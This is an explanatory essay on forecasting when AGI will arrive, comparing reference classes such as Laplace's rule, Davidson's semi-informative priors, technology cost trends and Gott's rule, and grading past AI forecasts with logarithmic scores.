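Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, found that the best forecasters tend to start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable cases. They then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the case in front of them.

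AGI has no obvious comparable cases, so people who take the outside view can reach different forecasts by choosing different reference classes, the sets of past cases they treat as comparable. Those who expect a long wait can compare AGI with other inventions that took many decades, while those who expect it soon can compare AI progress with other technological trends, most of which continued.

### Long-sought inventions

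In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked how likely AGI should seem to them. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

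The simplest answer uses the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes:

chance of success on the next trial = 1/(*n* + 2)

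By 2020, AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years. Given that record, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of AGI at 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. At the start of 2027, after 71 years of failure, the same rule gives a 2.7% chance of AGI in the next two years.

Davidson thought these figures were too high. Before any failures are observed, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which nobody should have believed about such an ambitious project. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

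He therefore used a more general formula:

chance of success on the next trial = 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here 1/*N* is the chance of success on the first trial, and a larger *v* means that failures lower the estimate more slowly. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson kept *v* at 1 but preferred an *N* of about 300, and considered anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. With *N* at 300, the annual chance falls only from 1/300 to 1/364 after 64 failures, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Decades without AGI are therefore weak evidence against it. The 4% is low mostly because Davidson assumed from the start that AGI would be hard.

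Davidson chose *N* by looking at several kinds of past achievement. He thought the most relevant were technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and arrived at 1/300 after allowing for the failures the list omits. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being settled each year. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that he set an upper limit of 1/130. He called all of these arguments fairly weak.

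The starting date matters too. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036, as Davidson calculated it from the end of 2020.

| First-trial chance | Counting from 2000 | From 1956 | From 1650 | From 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

There is a case for each start date: computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around 2000, philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols around 1650, and people have arguably been trying to automate their work since the first societies. The last column is misleading because it counts a year in the Bronze Age as much as a modern one. When Davidson gave less weight to years with little growth or technological progress, the 1/300 figure for 5000 BC rose to about 3%. The choice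 between 1956 and 2000 hardly matters if the first-trial chance is 1/300 or less, but under Laplace's rule, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance from 20% to 43%.

Instead of counting each year as a trial, Davidson also tried counting each percentage increase in total research effort, or in the compute used for the largest AI systems. These inputs were growing quickly, so many more trials would happen before 2036, and his central estimate rose from 4% to 8% for research effort and 15% for compute. When trials are measured by compute, slower compute growth lowers the chance of AGI in any given year because fewer trials take place.

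Davidson weighted the different versions and reached a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, though he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explainer posted on LessWrong, objected that the idea of a "first trial" makes no sense for AGI and called the result useless. Davidson had already tested part of this objection with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the annual chances of AGI in these models were within a factor of two of those in his main model.

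A bigger weakness is that the imagined hermit knows nothing about how good AI has become. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The hermit also wouldn't know about METR's time horizons or its report on Anthropic, so the figures could now be too low.

### Technological trends

The second reference class contains technologies that were already improving. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how far such trends can be trusted, using the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. At various past dates, they fitted a trend to the previous six years of data and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting forecasts, more than 6,000 in all, with what happened.

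In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes, then for a forecast τ years ahead:

expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/*m*

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the measured rate of improvement. When that rate is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the typical error one year ahead. Actual errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but were larger because good years tended to follow good years, and bad years bad ones. Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-improving technologies are harder to predict. The typical yearly shock is roughly three-quarters as large as the yearly improvement.

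These results give a rough idea of how far AI could depart from its long-run trend. In the earlier example, the time horizon is 16 hours in January 2027. If horizons have doubled every seven months for seven years, or 1.7 times a year, the typical yearly shock would be about 1.3 doublings. Over the next 28 months, horizons would double four times on trend, with a typical error of about 2.3 doublings, or 2.9 after allowing for runs of good and bad years.

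Reaching a working-year horizon by April 2029 would take seven doublings, three more than the trend predicts. The chance of seven or more doublings is about 15%, and so is the chance of one or none. On this evidence, neither a long period of four-month doublings nor a near-halt would be extremely surprising.

The comparison has limits. Farmer and Lafond measured costs, not capabilities, and AI's time horizons have grown faster than any cost in their data has fallen. The fastest-falling cost was that of DNA sequencing, which halved about every ten months. They also left out 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power.

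Forecasting from effort doesn't provide much of a check on forecasting from time. Under Wright's law, costs fall as cumulative production rises, whatever the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that forecasts based on Wright's law usually miss in the same direction as forecasts based on time, and by a similar amount.

#### Sudden jumps

Some trends don't continue smoothly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the old rate it delivered at once. Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years' worth of progress in explosive energy per weight. Ten events clearly delivered more than a century's worth, and the average trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year. This rate is probably too high for technology in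 general, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps. The two AI trends they studied, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years.

That 0.1% is not the probability of early AGI. An overnight jump in horizons from 16 hours to a working year would equal only about four years of progress at seven months per doubling, too little for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity. METR's findings put Anthropic about one year ahead of its old trend.

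Lasting changes of pace are more relevant, and they are much more common. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking, but if the pattern is real, a jump makes further fast progress more likely.

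The fast periods in her cases ended in different ways. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.4 kelvin a year until researchers discovered new materials in 1986 and 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Flight speed records began to climb eight times as fast in 1956 but later stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes that halt to the limits of the last engine type and an unwillingness to pay for a better one. Egyptian builders raised the record height for a structure from 13 metres to 146 in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

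### The age of the trend

A forecaster who knows nothing about a trend except its age can still estimate how long it will last. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for this:

chance that a trend *t* years old lasts at least *s* more years = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

An observer who comes across something at a random moment in its life is equally likely to be at any point from its beginning to its end. If it has lasted *t* years so far, it will last at least *s* more years only if the fraction of its life already over is at most *t*/(*t* + *s*). The probability of this is also *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is one half when *s* equals *t*, so the median forecast is that it will last as long again as it has lasted so far.

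Astral Codex Ten does the same calculation and calls it Lindy's law. It dates the current era of AI from 2019 and gets a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The table shows how much the answer depends on what the forecaster measures the age of.

| Trend | Approximate age in late 2026 | Lasts 1 more year | Lasts 2 more | Lasts 5 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress at Anthropic | 1 year | 50% | 33% | 17% |
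| Faster growth in time horizons | 3 years | 75% | 60% | 38% |
| Rapid AI progress since 2019 | 7 years | 88% | 78% | 58% |
| Transformers as the leading design | 9 years | 90% | 82% | 64% |
| AI research without AGI | 70 years | 99% | 97% | 93% |

The transformer is the design behind today's language models. The figure for its age comes from Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which uses it to suggest that the next equally revolutionary idea is about nine years away. The calculation in the bottom row is almost the same as Laplace's rule.

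Gott's rule is a weak prior, partly because it assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, but people pay more attention to AI when a lot is happening. A commenter on the *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* similarly argued that if the number of people interested in AI timelines grows exponentially until someone builds AGI, the median person among them lives just one doubling time before AGI, so most of them should expect it sooner than the rule implies.

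The rule also counts a trend as ended whether it slows down or speeds up. On a strict reading, the seven-year trend has already ended once, when it sped up in 2024.

The rule's main flaw is that it leaves out what people know about causes. Astral Codex Ten recommends it only for a process that is a complete mystery. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it would not forecast the epidemic from how long it has lasted. AI forecasters know less, but they have OpenAI's projection that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028.

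### Persistence or reversion

In practice, anyone who extrapolates AI progress has to choose between the second and third rows of the table. A recent fast stretch could continue, or progress could return to its longer trend.

Todd faced this question in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, based on the company's index, to represent six months of progress in two months. He considered four explanations, and each leads to a different forecast.

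| Explanation | What it implies for later models |
|---|---|
| Mythos was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up | The old pace returns |
| Anthropic increased training compute by an unusually large amount | Progress came early, and the next gains are slower |
| AI is learning general skills for long tasks | The faster pace continues |
| AI is making Anthropic's researchers far more productive | The pace keeps rising |

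Todd found the first two most plausible. Mythos cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large, and a company can't repeat such an increase every few months. He doubted that AI was yet helping researchers enough to explain the result. He expected something like AGI in three to four years if the earlier trend continued, and in one to two years if progress had accelerated.

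Todd also listed signs to watch for, including whether Mythos would reach an 80% time horizon of about six hours. METR's estimate was only about half that, which favoured the cautious explanations. Another sign was whether the next big models would also be above the trend. METR's November report suggests that Anthropic's were, so a fluke is now a poor explanation. An unusually large training run is also a less convincing explanation than it was, because METR was confident that training compute wasn't the cause. The case for persistence has become stronger since Todd wrote, at least for Anthropic.

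Aggregate trends can also mislead because a total can accelerate even when each company grows at a steady rate. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, their combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, and to an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd wondered whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it had no more market share to take from OpenAI. An index of the best models could accelerate in the same way if a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one.

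Some of the acceleration in time horizons may come from how the difficulty of tasks varies with their length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, while outside that range difficulty rises about as METR assumed. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

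The best models crossed the easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the speed-up that METR dates from 2023 or 2024 may have come from crossing it. But in the year to February 2026, horizons grew from one hour to about twelve on tasks outside that range, doubling every three to four months. If the later model's horizon were only five hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, the doubling time would be a little over five months, still shorter than in the old trend.

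Anyone arguing for reversion also has to explain why the fast period should end. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes that the underlying language models reached a plateau, and that training them to reason produced a burst of progress that will also level off. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data to estimate when growth begins to slow. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so a short data series can't show when the slowdown will come. OpenAI's perplexity figures are also evidence against a lasting plateau, if Mowshowitz is right to trust them.

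Farmer and Lafond's results support giving the longer trend a lot of weight. Their forecasts improved as they fitted the trend to more years of data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested. Grace's cases show that real changes of pace are also common, so it would be wrong to ignore three years of faster growth.

One compromise is to set the weights using Gott's rule. In January 2027 the faster stretch will be three years old. Under the rule, it has a 73% chance of lasting until February 2028, when the horizon would reach a working month if it kept doubling every four months, and a 56% chance of lasting until April 2029, when the horizon would reach a working year at the same pace.

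### Choosing the class

Critics of this approach say that a forecaster can reach any conclusion by choosing the right reference class. Gott's rule gives a 78% chance that the seven-year trend lasts two more years, and a 97% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in those two years. Anyone who thinks two more years of the trend would produce AGI has to reject at least one of these numbers, and the rule provides no basis for deciding which.

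Even a narrow reference class can contain technologies that develop very differently. Solar panels and nuclear power both entered practical use in the late 1950s as new ways to generate electricity, so a forecaster in 1960 could have put them in the same class. Farmer and Lafond report that solar modules had become about 2,330 times cheaper by 2013, while nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled in cost.

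Forecasters can reduce the problem by using several classes and showing the result from each. For example, a reader might want the chance of AGI by April 2029 and think there is a 30% chance that a working-year horizon would amount to AGI. Laplace's rule gives about 3%. The errors of past technological forecasts give a 15% chance of reaching that horizon by then, which multiplied by 30% is about 5%. The age of the faster stretch gives a 56% chance of reaching it, which multiplied by 30% is about 17%. The simple average is 8%, but the range from 3% to 17% is more informative because it shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of class.

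It also helps to write down the reference class, the starting date and what would count as the end of the trend before doing the arithmetic. This only partly keeps forecasters from choosing a class for the answer it gives, since people who follow AI already know roughly what each answer will be. It works better for their next forecast, when they can't switch to a more convenient class unnoticed.

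Specific evidence can outweigh the prior if its likelihood ratio is high enough. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. Laplace's rule gives a 2.7% chance of AGI in 2027 or 2028, which is odds of 1 to 36, so evidence with a ratio of 36 would raise the chance to 50%. Davidson's preferred starting value of 1/300 gives about 0.5%, and reaching 50% from there would take a ratio of 185.

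METR's findings do not easily reach such a ratio, because the hypothesis "AGI by the end of 2028" would also be false if AGI arrived in 2032, and fast progress in 2026 would be quite likely in that case too. Hardly anyone would have expected the findings if AGI were a century away, so they are much better evidence that AGI will arrive in the next decade or so than that it will arrive in the next two years.

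A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Davidson's prior excludes all evidence of how capable AI has become, so a forecaster can fairly update it on METR's time horizons. An estimate based on the age of the time-horizon trend already uses those measurements, so it should not be updated on them again.

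## Track records of the forecasters

Many forecasters made numerical predictions about AI in 2025 and 2026 that readers can now check. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions, including his own, with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

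The table combines his figures with the Forecasting Research Institute's. Annualised revenue means income at the current rate, multiplied up to a full year.

| Measure | Forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
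| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's own pages support Todd's general conclusion but weaken two of his examples. Todd says AI reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%, for GPT-5.2 on one quarter's problems. A reader notes in a comment there that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Eight out of 15 would be 53%, so the two figures may differ by only three problems. Even the lower figure matches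 what the median expert had just predicted for the end of 2030.

Todd also says that most people expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published its figure for Mythos on 8 May. The figure exceeded the public's median year-end forecast but not the experts' or the superforecasters', though more than seven months of the year remained. All three groups had expected the record to roughly double by the end of the year. It doubled within three weeks of the survey's opening, though partly because of when METR happened to publish.

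Scoring forecasts before their deadline also favours the conclusion that people underestimated progress. In October 2026, a result could already have exceeded its December forecast, but nobody could yet confirm that it would fall short. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of all frontier AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he admits may prove too optimistic.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated the first as a gain of two points.

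### Better forecasts for 2025

Some people predicted the benchmark results well. The survey that Epoch AI analysed also asked its respondents, most of them fairly junior, what would happen during 2025.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
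| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group was nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, so "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong for benchmarks. The group's largest error was on revenue, and an outdated starting figure explains only part of it. Epoch AI estimates that even with up-to-date numbers, the respondents would have forecast at most about $19 billion.

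Hardly anyone foresaw how well AI would do at research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, was about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems. Mathematicians may need several years to validate it, but Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

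Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Other forecasts were too early, including one commentator's estimate of a 60% chance that OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025.

### *AI 2027* and similar forecasts

*AI 2027* is the easiest early-AGI forecast to grade because it contains many numbers tied to specific dates. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but he and his co-authors wanted to offer specific hypotheses.

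The AI Futures Project graded the overall pace of events at 65% in February 2026 and 70–90% in August, but the pace varied widely between areas. The scenario had the biggest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. The lowest grade in February was for AI's uplift to AI research. In a comment on Second Thoughts, someone who seems to have helped with the grading says this was mostly because the group had changed its mind about the level of uplift, rather than about how fast it was growing. The AI Futures Project adds that it wrote the scenario before METR published a study in which AI failed to speed up experienced developers. The group later estimated that uplift in late 2025 was about what the scenario had assumed for early 2025.

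The group then made the opposite error and underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. In August 2026 its members each ran their forecasting model with their own settings. Lifland and colleagues admit that even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November, which is the factor they now infer from METR's report. If they are right, AI's contribution to the pace of progress, previously the scenario's worst prediction, is now five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. They haven't settled on an explanation, and one possibility is that the estimates of uplift are too unreliable to grade any forecast.

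In 2021 Kokotajlo also described what he thought AI would look like each year until 2026, and most of that forecast was correct, according to Astral Codex Ten. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

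Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as undecided and two as too early to grade. It rates the prediction that open-source models would fade as clearly wrong. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which co-wrote the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, and it is not yet known which of them was closer.

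### Dates that came and went

People have predicted human-level AI since the field began. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, wrote that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them from the 1950s and 1960s. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and recent predictions resembled old ones that had already failed. A date 20 years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to be interesting but too far off to check soon. Predictions of AGI within two years don't fit this pattern, and they will be easy to check.

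Company leaders have often named nearer dates, and missed them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five prominent predictions whose deadlines have passed. The success was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2025. The failures were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists unnecessary by about 2021
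- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months of March 2025

The verdict on the last prediction can depend heavily on its wording. In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata also marks it false but says the number of lines isn't the relevant measure, and readers argued about whether Amodei had meant the number of lines. According to Observer (2026), an Anthropic manager claimed in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. If that was accurate, the prediction came true at Anthropic within months of its deadline, though not across the industry.

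Todd suggests correcting for this bias by allowing up to three times as long as company leaders predict, because what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. Anthropic said in early 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. With Todd's correction, the range becomes late 2026 to about 2030. But the correction is based on short-range forecasts, and a two-year forecast may need a larger one. Amodei said in 2023 that something much like AGI was two to three years away, and he gave the same estimate in 2025. Musk has promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year since 2015.

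Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that there has been none. A popular commentator wrongly predicted in 2025 that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Effects on particular groups are harder to rule out. In the last quarter of 2025, unemployment was 5.7% among recent American graduates and 4.4% overall, and Observer attributes part of the weakness in entry-level jobs to AI.

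Over the past two years, the most accurate forecast was that AI would improve very quickly but change the wider economy slowly. This counts against treating slow economic change as evidence of slow AI progress, and equally against expecting the economy to change as soon as benchmark scores do.

### Claims that progress had hit a wall

A claim that AI has stopped improving is also a forecast, and most such claims have aged badly.

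| Date | Claim | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Yann LeCun of Meta: no model trained on text, however powerful, would learn that an object moves with the table it rests on | GPT-4 answered his example correctly about a year later |
| March 2022 | Gary Marcus: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 |
| Late 2024 | Press reports: larger pre-training runs are bringing smaller gains | In December OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% |
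| August 2025 | Various commentators: GPT-5 shows that progress has stalled | METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 3.5 hours to 12 in six months |

The reports of late 2024 were partly right. OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that pre-training had stalled at the time, but the reports were wrong about AI as a whole because developers had found another way to improve their models. This bears on Toby Ord's premise that no other method will take over, since forecasters who relied on that premise in 2024 were proved wrong within weeks.

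Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* offers an explanation for why people keep concluding that AI progress has stalled. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, so models that could follow them felt revolutionary. Later models have fewer entirely new abilities left to introduce, and their improvements feel smaller to an ordinary user even when they matter a great deal to a programmer or mathematician.

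A more careful pessimism spread during 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that many people in the industry had hoped reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would also make models better at messier work. As the year went on, this didn't seem to be happening, and people lengthened their timelines. The acceleration at Anthropic makes those longer timelines look like a mistake, but it doesn't show that the gains extend to messier work, because METR measured it mostly on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

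Sceptics have done best with narrow predictions. Marcus drew up a list of tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and said in 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of that year. jessicata marks this prediction correct. Progress in AI has also stalled before, in the 1970s and again around 1990, when funding collapsed after results fell short of what researchers had promised.

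Two of the slow forecasts can't be judged yet. The slowdown Ord predicts isn't due until 2027. *My AI Predictions for 2027* states that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year. METR's report already makes this second forecast doubtful, although people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully".

### Turning a record into a weight

A list of hits and misses doesn't show how much more to trust one forecaster than another. For that, a reader needs the probabilities they gave. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster assigned to what actually happened:

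score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The logarithmic scoring rule scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 100% scores 0, 50% scores −0.69, 1% scores −4.6, and 0% scores minus infinity. Forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes that an event is 70% likely and reports *p* expects to score 0.7 × ln *p* + 0.3 × ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0.7.

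The score is useful here because the ratio of two forecasters' probabilities is a likelihood ratio. For a reader who is unsure whether forecaster A or forecaster B has the better picture of AI:

new odds of A over B = old odds × (A's probability ÷ B's probability)

Over several independent questions the ratios multiply, which is equivalent to adding up each forecaster's log scores and comparing the totals. The Brier score, used in many forecasting contests, is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome and doesn't have this property. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get Brier scores of 0.980 and 0.998, which look almost equally bad. But the first forecaster thought the event ten times as likely, so a reader should shift trust towards that forecaster by a factor of ten.

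#### An example from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions. Four of the questions that have since resolved were about what AI would achieve. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
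|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| All four, if independent | 0.20% | 0.0031% | 65 |

The experts' log scores add up to −6.2 and the superforecasters' to −10.4. The difference of about 4.2 corresponds to the factor of 65 in the bottom row. A reader who began by trusting the two groups equally would now put 98.5% of that trust in the experts. But this only compares the two groups, and someone who had given each result a 50% chance would have beaten the experts by a factor of 31.

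The ratio of 65 is far too high, because the four results aren't independent. All four misses happened because language models improved faster than people expected. If the four questions are effectively one question, a reasonable ratio is the geometric mean of the four ratios, the fourth root of 65, or 2.8. The experts' share of the trust is then 74%. The right ratio is somewhere between 2.8 and 65, and a reader who thinks the four questions contain as much information as two independent ones would use the square root of 65, or about 8.

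Across all 38 resolved questions, not just those on AI, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Part of the experts' success on AI may therefore come from a general tendency to expect fast technological progress, which improves accuracy only when progress is fast.

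The same arithmetic applies to the AI Futures Project's model. If a rival model had given a 20% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of at least 1.7, trust in the rival relative to Kokotajlo's version should rise by a factor of at least five, assuming the 1.7 figure is correct. If the true speed-up is smaller, trust should instead shift slightly toward Kokotajlo's version, by a factor of about 1.2.

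### From next year's benchmarks to the date of AGI

A forecaster who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into when AGI will arrive. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Those with longer timelines did very slightly better, but Epoch AI found the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was also almost unrelated to people's views on the risk of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided little evidence about whose long-range judgments to believe.

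We would expect this if the two camps disagree mainly about what benchmark scores mean, as Lifland and Ege Erdil do. In that case, asking more benchmark questions would not distinguish the two camps.

The research on good forecasters covers much shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. niplav writes that information about the accuracy of long-range forecasts is "basically non-existent", partly because people state them too vaguely to grade. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises a larger study of about a million resolved questions, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened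 but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

Forecasting skill does not always carry over, even between closely related kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The headline forecasts of early AGI are also conditional.

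A reader can include this doubt in the weight. Suppose there is an even chance that the experts' advantage on the four AI questions carries over to AGI. The experts should get 74% of the weight if it does and 50% if it doesn't, which averages to 62%. In 2022 the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. Weighting the two groups equally gives a forecast of 5%. The adjusted weights give 6%, and even the exaggerated factor of 65 gives only 8.9%. A weighted average always falls within the range of the forecasts, so reweighting can't correct a mistake about AGI that both groups share.

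Extrapolated trends also have a good record. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later applied the same idea to AI's own forecasting ability and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the likely date at July 2026 or earlier, a few months ahead of the central estimate but well inside the interval. However, many of the tournament's questions were about things that change slowly, which made them easy to answer by extrapolation. A trend line can't show what happens when the trend changes pace, or what level of ability counts as AGI.

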